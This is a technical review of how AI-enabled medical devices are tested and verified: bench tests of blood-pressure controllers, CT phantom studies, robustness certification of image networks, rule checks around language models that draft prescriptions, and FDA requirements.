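At an hour per patient, testing 10,000 virtual patients on a HIL bench would take about 14 months. Tivay and colleagues therefore choose a few virtual patients deliberately. Their patient generator describes the population with a bell-shaped distribution over the model's parameters. They find the directions in which patients vary most, and place two virtual patients along each one, on opposite sides of the average:

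patient = average ± √(l + κ) × (one standard deviation along that direction)

Here l is the number of directions and κ is a number that the tester chooses. With l = 4 and κ = 10, there are eight such patients, each about 3.7 standard deviations from the average, plus the average patient. To estimate a performance measure for the whole population, the tester takes a weighted average of the nine results, with a weight of 10/14 for the average patient and 1/28 for each of the others.

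Each simulated patient bled until their blood pressure fell to 45 mmHg, stayed at that pressure for 15 minutes, and then received fluid from the controller with a target of 70 mmHg. Another bleed followed half an hour later. From the nine runs, the researchers estimated that the pressure takes 561 seconds to rise, with little variation between patients (standard deviation 34 seconds), and that patients need 696 mL of fluid, with much more variation (standard deviation 317 mL).

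This method is efficient for estimating averages but poor at finding rare failures. None of the nine simulated patients is extreme in two directions at once, and a patient who would die in the bench test carries a weight of under 4%. Developers should therefore report each run as well as the averages. Tivay and colleagues say that the estimates still need checking against new studies.

In a related poster, Tivay, Bighamian and colleagues put the same nine virtual patients through a software-only test and a HIL test. The patients and their bleeding were identical, so any difference in the results comes from the equipment. The comparison takes only nine extra software runs, and developers can use it to see which of their in-silico results they can rely on.

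#### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

The best-known patient model in medical-device testing is the University of Virginia (UVA)/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. Its equations describe how meals, insulin and the liver change a person's glucose, and it includes virtual adults, adolescents and children. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin systems before human trials. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* treats the FDA's acceptance of simulated tests as a sign of how accurate these models had become.

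The acceptance covered one stage of testing for one kind of device. The simulator was still not a substitute for human trials or a complete model of diabetes, and a later version was still extending it from a single meal to a whole day. The University of Virginia's insulin network was also trained on simulated patients, so good results on the same simulator would show that it had learned to treat those patients, but not whether it would work for patients unlike them.

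#### When the bench and the animal disagree

Sriram and colleagues at Duke University tested one kind of controller in software, on a bench and in two pigs. The bench setup used a 100 mL bag of saline in place of a patient, with a hospital monitor and a custom syringe pump. Once the pressure first came within 5 mmHg of its target, they measured how much of the time it was within that range. It was in range 91% of the time on the bench, 94% in the pig given clevidipine, which lowers blood pressure, and 57% in the pig given norepinephrine, where it never settled.

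The saline bag responds to the pump at once, but norepinephrine takes time to act and wear off, so the bench was bound to make control look too easy. But the pig given norepinephrine was also cold, bleeding and undergoing major surgery, in which trainees removed its spleen and both kidneys. The researchers call this a confounder, and no one can tell how much of the gap came from the surgery and how much from the bench. They describe the bench as a test of the hardware and the algorithm, not of any particular drug, and it worked for that purpose.

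### Turning a run into numbers

A run produces thousands of pressure readings, which testers summarise with a few standard measures. They start from the *performance error* of each reading P, as a percentage of the target T:

PE = 100 × (P − T) / T

Snider and colleagues use three measures that build on it:

- *Median performance error* (MDPE) is the median of the PE values. It shows whether the pressure tends to be too high or too low.
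- *Median absolute performance error* (MDAPE) is the median of the PE values without their signs. It shows how far off the pressure typically is.
- *Wobble* is the median distance of the PE values from the MDPE. It shows how much the pressure varies around its own typical level.

For five invented readings and a target of 65 mmHg, the calculation looks like this:

| Reading (mmHg) | 52 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 71 | Median |
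|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE (%) | −20.0 | −7.7 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +9.2 | MDPE = −1.5 |
| PE without its sign (%) | 20.0 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 | MDAPE = 7.7 |
| Distance from the MDPE (%) | 18.5 | 6.2 | 0 | 3.1 | 10.8 | Wobble = 6.2 |

The MDPE alone would suggest excellent control, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Medians also don't reflect how extreme the worst reading is. If the first reading were a life-threatening 30 mmHg instead of 52, all three measures would stay the same.

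Testers therefore need measures of the extremes too. The Army researchers record the overshoot and the total area between the pressure curve and the target, with separate totals for the periods above and below it. They also record the share of time within 5 mmHg of the target, which they call effectiveness. A safety report should add the lowest pressure and the longest continuous time below a dangerous level.

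### Ten vasopressor controllers on one bench

In April 2026, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues used the Army bench to compare five controller designs for giving norepinephrine (*Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*). They tuned each one twice, once to act aggressively and once conservatively. The simulated patient bled slowly, at 10 mL per minute, and received no fluid. Each controller had 30 minutes to raise blood pressure from 35, 45 or 55 mmHg to 65 mmHg and hold it there.

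One of the five designs learned its dosing from pig data. Its two inputs are the distance from the target and how fast that distance is changing. Each input has three overlapping categories, which gives nine combinations, with one rule for each. Each rule has its own linear formula for the dose, and the controller averages the nine results, giving more weight to the rules that fit the current state better. If each category's curve has the usual three adjustable numbers and each formula has three, training sets 45 numbers. The Virginia insulin network is far larger and deeper, so this study provides almost no evidence about networks of that kind. Engineers can also inspect a two-input controller easily by plotting its dose for every state. The researchers limited how far the controller's output could change the dose, so they tested the learned rules and the limiter together.

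The other designs were a PID controller, a set of five hand-written rules, a controller that estimates and compensates for unexplained influences on the pressure, and one that raises the dose only when the effect of the previous increase is fading.

| Design | Tuning | Time within 5 mmHg of target, from 35 / 45 / 55 mmHg | Largest overshoot | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | Conservative | 85% / 91% / 98% | 0.5% | 0.67 |
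| Learned rules | Aggressive | 89% / 93% / 97% | 4.8% | 4.53 |
| Hand-written rules | Conservative | 82% / 93% / 97% | 6.3% | 1.38 |
| Hand-written rules | Aggressive | 89% / 51% / 5% | 21.2% | 687.19 |
| Disturbance-estimating | Conservative | 74% / 84% / 93% | 2.1% | 1.99 |
| Disturbance-estimating | Aggressive | 87% / 90% / 92% | 8.1% | 4.29 |
| PID | Conservative | 70% / 84% / 93% | 3.2% | 11.52 |
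| PID | Aggressive | 86% / 90% / 92% | 8.0% | 24.25 |
| Patient-following | Conservative | 47% / 77% / 98% | 5.8% | 72.21 |
| Patient-following | Aggressive | 85% / 90% / 97% | 5.2% | 7.91 |

The conservative learned controller scored best and barely overshot. The aggressive hand-written rules did worst overall. From 55 mmHg, they drove the pressure to about 79 mmHg and kept it near the target for only a minute and a half of the 30 minutes. Their pump rate hardly varied within any two-minute window, which suggests that the controller held its dose when it should have cut it, even though one of its rules calls for a decrease. Testing only from 35 mmHg would have missed this problem, because from there the aggressive rules scored slightly better than the conservative learned controller, 1.23 against 1.29.

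#### What the score measures

For each scenario, Lopez and colleagues divided every measure by its median across the ten controllers. They combined the results into terms for stability, overshoot, undershoot and drug use, added these up, and multiplied the sum by a term for accuracy. When they doubled or halved the weight of any one term, the top three controllers stayed in the same order.

The score is useful for choosing which designs to develop further, which was the purpose of the study, but it cannot show that a controller is safe. A score of 0.67 is relative to the nine other controllers, so adding or removing a design would change it even though the controller would treat patients the same way.

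A pass criterion has to be absolute. Suppose clinicians required the pressure to be within 5 mmHg of the target for at least 80% of every run, and never more than 5% above the target. Only the two learned controllers would pass. The conservative disturbance-estimating controller, which came third, would spend too little time near the target, and the conservative hand-written rules, which came second, would overshoot too far. If the overshoot limit were 7%, the hand-written rules and the aggressive patient-following controller would also pass. Because the choice of limits affects which controllers pass, developers should set them before seeing any results, as with the thresholds in a proof.

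#### Whether the ranking would hold up

The researchers ran each controller once in each scenario. Even if a controller passed all three runs and the runs counted as independent samples of real use, the zero-failure formula would only bound its failure rate below 63%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure, or about 30 hours on the bench. That is too long to spend on each of ten candidates, but reasonable for the one that goes forward.

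Repeated runs would also help explain an unexpected difference in drug use. The bench converts each infusion rate into a pressure rise through a fixed formula, so two controllers that hold the same pressure should need about the same rate. Starting from 35 mmHg, the conservative learned controller averaged 1.01 mL per minute and the conservative hand-written rules averaged 1.87, although both got close to the target in about four minutes and stayed there. The bench may have drifted between runs, or its valve may respond differently to different patterns of dosing. The difference matters because the score rewards low drug use, though the learned controller would probably have ranked first anyway because of its accuracy.

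The learned controller may also have had an easier test than the others, because its training data and the bench both come from pigs. Lopez and colleagues describe ten female Yorkshire pigs of about 40 kg, which bled until their pressure was 35 mmHg and then received norepinephrine at 4 micrograms per millilitre. Berard and colleagues give the same description of the animals whose data were used for the bench's valve. The two papers probably used the same pigs, although their dose steps agree only up to 8 micrograms per minute. If so, the bench can show that the controller learned those pigs' responses, but it provides little evidence of how the controller would perform on a patient who responds differently.

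The description of the training does not resolve this. The researchers report validating on animals that were not in the training data, but they also say they used all the available datasets for both training and validation. They then adjusted the controllers on the bench itself. A reviewer should ask which animals' data were used to develop the controller, which were used to build the bench, and which were used for neither. If no animals were kept out of both, the developers need new ones before they can claim that the controller generalises.

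#### What the bench left out

The study covered only the first half of a vasopressor treatment. Once a surgeon stops the bleeding or the patient receives blood, the dose has to come down, and stopping too fast can make blood pressure crash. Lopez and colleagues left this *weaning* for later work. Studying it will need more animal data as well as more bench time, because each pig had at most one dose reduction and only three pigs provided a matched comparison between raising and lowering the dose. In those three, the delay in the pressure response differed significantly between increases and decreases.

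The bench also measures success by pressure alone. In a patient who has lost a lot of blood, a vasopressor can produce a good pressure reading while narrowing the arteries so that the heart pumps less blood. The valve changes only the pressure, so it cannot reproduce this harm, and a controller that gives such a patient too much drug could still get an excellent score. The valve also does not reproduce the brief peak that often followed a dose change in the pigs, which probably makes controllers that change the dose in large steps look better than they are.

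#### Why an aggressive controller won in 2022

Snider, Berard and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about tuning in an earlier comparison on the same bench, *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers for the Autonomous Management of Hypotension* (2022). They tested eight controllers that give fluid, including PID controllers they had developed for *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* (2022). An aggressive controller with hand-written rules did best overall.

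The simulated patients in the 2022 study could bleed at up to 140 mL per minute, 14 times the rate in the vasopressor study, and in the hardest scenario their blood stopped clotting after five minutes. In that scenario, four of the eight controllers, three of them conservative, kept the pressure near the target less than 20% of the time. The other four kept it there more than 70% of the time. A conservative controller cannot keep up with heavy bleeding, but it does well when the patient is bleeding slowly and needs only a small correction.

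In 2022, a pressure more than 5% above the target broke the simulated clot and restarted the bleeding. In the newer vasopressor scenarios, the bleeding continued at the same slow rate even when the pressure overshot, so an overshoot of 21% lowered a controller's score without making the simulated patient worse. Restoring the clot rule would make the newer test more realistic.

The 2022 study was also better designed in that the researchers ran every scenario on three versions of the reservoir, which represented an average pig and pigs one standard deviation to either side. Each controller therefore had 12 runs instead of three, and 12 passes would bound the failure rate below 22%. Snider and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of both scoring systems is that nobody yet knows what the best course of resuscitation is. Until clinicians settle that, a bench can rank controllers by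 how closely they follow a target, but not by how many patients they would save.

The bench has still been useful for development. The Army team used it to refine a different controller, which adjusts the flow of blood or fluid to each patient's response. Berard and colleagues report that this controller then worked in pigs.

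## Devices that read images, signals or text

Most authorized medical devices that contain AI give clinicians information rather than treating patients. For example, they mark a possible stroke on a scan, outline an organ or label a heart rhythm, and the clinician decides what to do next. The FDA's public list of these devices, which is not comprehensive, had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study of the entries up to December 2025, in which radiology had nearly the same share, with 1,094 of 1,430 authorizations. Radiology, cardiology and neurology together had 90.6%.

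Clinical trials of these devices are rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study that linked 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three of the devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions. Most of the evidence about a device therefore often dates from before its clinical use.

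When a device only reads, its output does not change its next input, so developers need neither a simulated patient that responds to treatment nor an invariant that covers repeated doses. But the input is a whole image or recording instead of eight numbers. Proofs about such devices mostly concern robustness, and bench tests check whether a real scanner or sensor produces suitable input for the network.

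### Playing a recording into the sensor

For a device that reads heart rhythms, testers can turn stored electrocardiograms back into voltages, scale them to the millivolt or so that electrodes pick up, and feed them into the device's terminals. This tests the network together with the amplifier, filters and chip, which a software replay would skip.

A recorded signal has already passed through the electronics of the device that captured it. If that device took 250 samples a second, the recording contains nothing above 125 Hz, so the bench cannot test how the new device handles interference at higher frequencies. Testers can add some of what is missing, such as mains hum or the signal from a loose electrode.

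### A phantom on two CT scanners

The equivalent for a scanner is a *phantom*, an object with known properties that testers scan in place of a patient. Computed tomography (CT) is a good example because a neural network may now produce the image itself. A CT scanner measures how strongly the body absorbs X-rays from many angles, and software turns the measurements into an image. The older method, *filtered back projection*, applies the same fixed calculation to every scan. *Deep-learning reconstruction* uses a network to suppress noise, so hospitals can use less radiation.

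In *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026) scanned the American College of Radiology's accreditation phantom, which has inserts of Teflon (to imitate bone), acrylic, polyethylene and air. They used a Canon scanner and a GE scanner at 12 doses each, from about 0.7 to 20 milligray. They compared each vendor's deep-learning images with images reconstructed from the same scans by filtered back projection.

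The main measure of sharpness is the finest pattern at which the image keeps half of an insert's contrast. At about 16 mGy, GE's algorithm improved this figure for bone by 3.7% to 14.7%, depending on the settings. Canon's algorithm changed it by between −21.3% and +83.6%. Some of Canon's gain may come from its pixels, which were half as wide as those in the filtered back projection images.

Canon's lung setting reduced sharpness by about a fifth on this measure, but the finest pattern that keeps a tenth of its contrast improved by 23% to 30%. A vendor could truthfully describe the setting as blurrier or sharper, depending on the cut-off used.

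As the dose fell, Canon's images lost sharpness while GE's stayed about the same. Canon's algorithm removed a larger share of the noise at lower doses, and the remaining noise became coarser. A hospital that measured only noise reduction would therefore conclude that Canon's algorithm works best at the doses where it blurs images most.

No radiologist read the phantom images, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Both vendors fund two of the three researchers. The phantom scans also did not cover some of the low doses used in practice. The hospital's GE protocol for finding objects stuck in a patient's airway uses 0.29 mGy, less than half the lowest dose in the GE phantom scans.

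### Why a simple phantom can mislead

Filtered back projection is linear, so the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images. Blur measured on a bone insert therefore also applies to a faint lesion. Noise changes predictably with dose, doubling when the dose falls to a quarter. Newer algorithms break this relation, as *Hybrid phantom for lung CT* points out, and the traditional measures of image quality are no longer adequate.

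An invented algorithm shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it erases any difference from the surroundings that is smaller than twice the noise, and leaves larger differences alone. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. If the noise is 5 HU at 16 mGy, it is 10 HU at 4 mGy, so the cut-off rises from 10 to 20 HU:

| Object | Difference from surroundings | At 16 mGy | At 4 mGy |
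|---|---|---|---|
| Bone insert in the phantom | 900 HU | Kept | Kept |
| Lesion | 15 HU | Kept | Erased |
| Fainter lesion | 8 HU | Erased | Erased |

A tester who measured sharpness on the bone insert and noise in a uniform part of the phantom would get excellent results for both at either dose. A real network is harder to predict because the details it preserves can also depend on the surrounding anatomy and on which lesions were in its training data.

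One response is to build a phantom that looks like a patient. For *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance* (2024), Im, Halliburton and colleagues 3D-printed a lung from a patient's CT scan that showed *ground-glass opacities*, hazy patches that can be cancer. They put the print inside rings that imitated a small and a medium-sized patient, and scanned it at doses from 0.5 to 20 mGy. The team, which included Philips staff, then looked for the lowest dose at which Philips' deep-learning images were no worse than filtered back projection at 12 mGy.

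Judged only by noise and contrast, the algorithm allowed dose cuts of 67% to 96% for the small patient and 50% to 96% for the medium one, depending on its strength. The researchers also compared the images with a 20 mGy scan of the same lung to check whether the structures were right. By that standard, the allowable cuts were 25% to 83% for the small patient and 50% to 83% for the medium one.

A 96% cut from 12 mGy gives 0.5 mGy, the lowest dose in the study. At the strongest setting, the noise and contrast measurements therefore showed no lower limit on dose, whereas the comparison of structures put it at about 2 mGy. Even these smaller cuts may be optimistic, because they rest on finding no statistically significant decline, which is weaker than showing that the images are equivalent.

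Measures of overall similarity can also miss the loss of a small lesion. Im and colleagues compared images over a square 13.5 cm wide. A nodule 5 mm across covers about 0.1% of that area, so an algorithm could erase it and barely change the score.

### Testing whether a reader finds the lesion

*Task-based* tests measure whether someone can do the job the image is for. Testers scan a phantom with and without a lesion, and readers score each image for how suspicious it looks. The usual measure is the detectability index:

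d′ = (average score with the lesion − average score without it) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a reader shown one image with a lesion and one without identifies the lesion image with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 76% for d′ = 1 and 92% for d′ = 2. If the algorithm has erased the lesion, d′ is 0 and the reader can only guess, even if the image looks clean.

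In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, several readers found more faint 1 cm lesions in realistic neck phantoms with deep-learning reconstruction than with either older method. The researchers suggest that doses as low as 0.5 mGy may be enough for this task, if doctors accept uncertainty about smaller features. All the images came from one scanner and showed the same neck anatomy. In *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026) used smaller, denser calcium-based lesions, 3 and 5 mm across, at doses from 0.8 to 15 mGy.

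If another AI device will read the images, the test should use that device as the reader and include every reconstruction setting the hospital uses. If the device finds the lesion in all of 60 scans of one phantom, the rule of 3 bounds its miss rate at 5%, but only for that lesion in that phantom, because the scans represent only one patient.

### Certifying a label

A classifier scores each possible answer and reports the one with the highest score. Its robustness around one scan, called *local robustness*, therefore depends on the gap between the top two scores. If "tumour" scores 2.1 and "no tumour" scores 0.4, a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to the pixels can close the gap of 1.7.

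The share of images that a verifier can certify may vary widely between networks that differ only in their random starting point. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks of this kind to read handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tested them with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of 256 grey levels. It certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

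Digits are much simpler than scans, but a developer who retrains a network on the same medical data should expect the certified share to change and run the verifier again. Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the one with the highest share. For a medical device, that practice seems defensible because the proofs apply to the network that ships, but the developer should measure the share again on images that played no part in the choice. In the digit experiment, the best networks on one half of the images were also the best on the other half, but in a second experiment, on photographs of frost on Mars, the link between results on the two halves was weak.

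A certificate for the label also leaves the network's confidence free to change. A network could keep calling a mole benign while its confidence went from 60% to 99%, and the doctor might then skip a biopsy. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to limit this on 11 sets of medical images, including blood cells, retinas and skin lesions. They sorted each network's answers into bins by confidence. For each bin they bounded the gap between confidence and accuracy under small changes to the images:

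gap ≤ gap on unchanged images + allowance for sampling + L × R

Here R is the permitted size of the change, and L is an estimate of how fast the confidence can vary. R is set to 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 28 × 28 image, alters each pixel by less than one grey level.

When the test images came from the same source as the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the bins. The bound was very loose, though, which makes these figures less impressive. For the two smaller transformer networks, it was on average 32 to 50 percentage points away from the true gap, loose enough that a group of answers with 90% confidence could be right only half the time.

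It is not a strict proof either. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the slope of the confidence at each image, and the slope could be steeper nearby. The sampling allowance covers chance variation in the set of images, but not wrong answers caused by the changes. The researchers fairly describe the work as an exploratory first step.

### Certifying an outline

A *segmentation* network labels every pixel, for example as lung or not lung, so a 512 × 512 X-ray needs 262,144 certificates at once. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write that segmentation of large images "defeats exact verification", and *NNV3*, their new version of the verifier NNV, uses conformal prediction instead.

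Earlier work had used randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of each image. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) published the first certified results for medical segmentation with this method. They added a second network that removes the noise before the segmentation network draws its outline.

Certifying each pixel separately by sampling is hopeless at this scale. For all 262,144 certificates to hold together with 99.9% probability, the simplest argument allows each one an error of about 4 in a billion. By the rule of 3, this would take nearly 800 million noisy copies. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid the problem by bounding the whole output at once:

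1. They make 4,000 randomly altered copies of an image, run the network on them, and record the region that its outputs span.
2. They make 8,000 more copies and measure how far each output falls from that region.
3. They widen the region by the second-largest of these distances.
4. They read off the range of scores for each pixel. A pixel is *robust* if its original label wins throughout, *non-robust* if another label always wins, and *unknown* otherwise.

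If the widened region missed more than 0.1% of possible copies, 8,000 random draws would include at least eight misses on average. The chance of one miss or none would be about 9 × e^(−8), or 0.3%. The researchers can therefore state with 99.7% confidence that the region contains the output for at least 99.9% of copies.

One study analysed robustness on 512 × 512 chest X-rays, using a network with 14.8 million parameters, and on 304 × 304 images of blood vessels in the retina. An analysis took about 6 minutes for the X-rays and 10 for the retinal images. Some tests changed the whole image slightly, and others darkened a random selection of bright pixels. The study reports the average share of robust pixels over 200 images, which varies with the size of the change.

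A tumour of 10 × 10 pixels occupies 0.04% of a 512 × 512 image, so 99.9% of the pixels could be proven robust while the robustness of the entire tumour remains unknown. Developers should therefore report the share of robust pixels separately for the lesion and for the border of the organ.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one concerns random changes, which is reasonable for ordinary scanner noise but gives little assurance about the worst possible change. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) looked for bad cases in a network that outlines kidneys, and found that altering under 3% of the input could make the network mislabel up to 20% of the output.

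### What a new scanner does to a certificate

If a hospital's new scanner produces images with 10% more contrast, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.88, a change more than ten times the 0.007 that Le and Cao allowed. Nearly every pixel would be outside the certified range, although a radiologist would read the image the same way. A change of reconstruction software could have a similar effect, judging by the differences Meier and colleagues measured.

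Developers can certify such changes directly. If x is the original scan, they can describe every image with altered contrast and brightness as:

x′ = x + a × x + b, for a from −0.1 to 0.1 and b from −0.05 to 0.05

Only a and b vary, so the verification problem has two inputs instead of 262,144 and is easy to split even when the network is large. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier, covers such changes, including gradual drift in brightness across an MRI scan. The certificate covers only the changes the developer described, but a radiologist can judge whether those are the right ones, which is hard to do for a limit of 0.007 per pixel.

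A different patient population is harder to account for, because no simple formula turns a scan of one patient into a scan of another. Fillioux and colleagues saw signs of this problem in three sets of organ images whose training and test data differ. For one network design, the bound held in only 23% to 57% of the bins on these three sets, compared with at least 95% on the other datasets.

A certified answer can also be wrong. A certified miss is arguably worse than an ordinary one because repeating the scan, the usual way to catch an error, would probably give the same wrong answer despite slightly different noise.

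### "Gives safe clinical advice" is not yet a formula

Some newer devices write text, such as a summary of a patient's record or a reply to a patient's question, using a *large language model*, a network that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Nobody can yet prove that such a device gives safe clinical advice, and the first difficulty is stating precisely what counts as safe advice.

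Whether a text reply is safe depends on facts about the patient that may never come up in the conversation. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" suits most people with a sprained ankle but could harm someone with kidney disease. Safety can also depend on what the reply leaves out. A reply about chest pain might contain only true statements and still be dangerous because it never mentions calling an ambulance. The insulin property compared one number with another, whereas a safety property for text replies would need a definition of what every possible reply means for every possible patient.

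The inputs to a text model are also hard to specify formally. If a model recognises 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 fragments, and no formula identifies the ones from people who are having a heart attack. Proving that the model is robust to small changes in a single message does not help much, because two patients can describe the same pain with no words in common.

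*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract* (2026) tested medical models that answer questions about images, and found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the multiple-choice answers, shifted scores by up to 20 points. Extra medical training did not fix this and sometimes made it worse. Developers can rule out sensitivity to answer order for a fixed set of questions by testing every order. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so 500 questions need 12,000 runs, provided that the model is set to give the same output for the same input. The result would not extend to other questions.

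Verifiers are also far from handling networks of this kind. Tumlin and colleagues say that NNV3 does not yet support attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, or networks that generate text step by step, though they have started work on attention. Even the winner of the 2026 competition had trouble with image transformers of at most 76,000 parameters, while a fairly small language model has 7 billion, about 90,000 times as many.

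The case for broader guarantees is statistical. The compute time of the sampling method in NNV3 depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its design, so in principle the method could extend to language models. A simpler version already works. If clinicians grade 3,000 independent conversations and find none unsafe, the rule of 3 puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe ones among similar conversations. At that rate, a service with 100,000 conversations a day could still have 100 unsafe ones. The result also no longer applies once the supplier changes the underlying model, a problem that the FDA raises in a discussion paper, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

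In the same paper, the FDA (2026) raises the idea of a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, in which benchmark tests are followed by confirmation in the clinic. This is a sensible approach to a system whose correct behaviour nobody can specify, but it would not prove that the system behaves correctly.

### Checking what the model may do

Developers can still prove things about the software around the model. Suppose a language model drafts prescriptions for a clinic. Instead of free text, it must fill in a form with the drug, the dose and the interval, and a small conventional program checks the form before anything happens. The rules could include:

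- **Dose range.** For a certain painkiller, a child may receive at most 15 mg per kilogram in one dose and 60 mg per kilogram in a day.
- **Interactions.** No new drug may form a forbidden pair with one the patient already takes.
- **Permitted actions.** The software may read the record and draft an order, but only a clinician's signature can release it.

For a 12 kg child, the first rule allows 180 mg per dose and 720 mg a day. If the model proposes 250 mg, the program rejects the order. As with insulin, the daily limit matters as much as the single-dose limit, so the program has to add up the doses the child has already had.

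The proof assumes the language model could write anything on the form, much as the Rocq proof for vancomycin treated the dosing network as an unknown function. It shows that no drug order breaks a rule, whatever the model proposes, so the supplier can replace the model without affecting the proof. Developers can check some parts by testing every case. A list of 2,000 drugs has about 2 million pairs, and a laptop can run each pair through the program with either drug prescribed first. This would expose a rule that blocks aspirin for a patient on warfarin but allows warfarin for a patient on aspirin.

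The most obvious gap in this protection is free text. If the model can also chat with the parent, it can write "give her another two spoonfuls" without using the form. The device would need to either block doses in conversation or insert them only from a form that has passed the check. Blocking them is hard to guarantee, because recognising every way of expressing a dose in ordinary language itself requires a learned model.

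The rules can also fail when their data are wrong or incomplete. If a nurse enters the child's weight as 26, in pounds, and the program treats the number as kilograms, the limit for one dose rises from 180 to 390 mg. The list of forbidden pairs may be out of date, or the patient may take a herbal remedy that nobody recorded.

Rules are also much better for blocking bad actions than for catching missing ones. Developers can write a rule that shows the emergency number whenever a patient reports chest pain, and prove that the program follows it. But the model first has to recognise that "it feels like a belt tightening around me" is a report of chest pain, and developers can only test how often it gets that right.

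## What regulators ask for and accept

As of December 2026, no regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a formal proof for a learned medical device, and no published approval appears to have relied on one. Bench testing is better established. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices has a section on hardware-in-the-loop tests, and its binding rule for automated insulin controllers requires results that engineers would normally get from bench tests. Manufacturers can still submit a proof as evidence that their software meets its specification, and several FDA documents allow for this.

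### Law, guidance and standards

Laws and regulations bind manufacturers. Guidance explains how a regulator currently interprets the law, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it meets the law. FDA guidance uses the word "should" for recommendations. Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless adopted into law. For example, ISO 13485, a standard for quality management in device companies, became part of the FDA's quality regulation on 2 February 2026.

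### The binding rule for insulin controllers

An automated insulin controller is a Class II (medium-risk) device in the United States, so its manufacturer has to meet *special controls*, which are binding requirements for one type of device. The regulation is 21 CFR 862.1356, and the consultancy Innolitics reproduces its text. It demands, among other things:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and show adequate performance
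- a human factors study, which tests whether people can use the device safely
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that the manufacturer has validated all the controls in the final design
- test results showing that the device copes with critical events, such as a blocked tube, while it is out of contact with the sensor or pump
- safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds

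The FDA can also require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after launch, to look for rare harms.

The text applies equally to a neural network and a conventional program. It does not require a proof, and a proof could not replace the clinical data. A proof about the reference network also would not meet the requirement for validation in the final design, because the pump runs a converted copy.

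The requirement about out-of-bounds data matters to anyone who submits a proof, because a proof covers only its input domain. If the domain ends at 400 mg/dL and the sensor reports 420, the device might pass 400 to the network, or it might stop and alert the user. The manufacturer has to choose the response and can then test it on a bench.

### Bench tests, simulations and animals

The 2023 closed-loop guidance is not binding, but it is the best public description of what FDA reviewers look for in these devices. It recommends stress testing the finished device in clinically relevant worst cases, using whatever combination of bench, computer, animal and human studies the device needs.

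The FDA says hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal failure modes and hardware limits early in development. The test bench can distort the results, so manufacturers should measure the accuracy and delay of the equipment that connects the device to the simulated patient. If the bench takes ten seconds to turn the simulated blood pressure into a signal, a controller that reads the pressure every five seconds always acts on old data, and a good device could fail the test.

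Simulated tests can supplement or replace animal and clinical studies, and the diabetes simulator has served as an alternative to animal tests since 2008. The FDA expects that manufacturers will generally evaluate a controller on a different patient model from the one they used to design it, and it recommends checking each model against independent data. Animal tests are for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer.

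A separate guidance, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), explains how to show that a model is credible. Under its risk-based approach, a model needs stronger support if an important decision depends heavily on it. In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA also discussed V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for the same purpose. The guidance covers models built from physics or known mechanisms. It doesn't cover neural networks trained to imitate a patient, so a manufacturer who uses one in bench testing can expect extra questions.

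The closed-loop guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. Instead, the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss a learned controller's design and test plan through its Q-Submission process, a formal way to get feedback before applying. A developer can use this process to ask whether a particular proof would help.

### Where a proof could fit

The FDA's 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, states that "testing alone cannot fully verify that software is complete and correct" and recommends combining tests with other techniques and a documented development process. A later FDA guidance replaced only the section on software for factories and quality systems, so this statement still stands. A company can follow the recommendation without formal proofs, for example by having engineers inspect the code.

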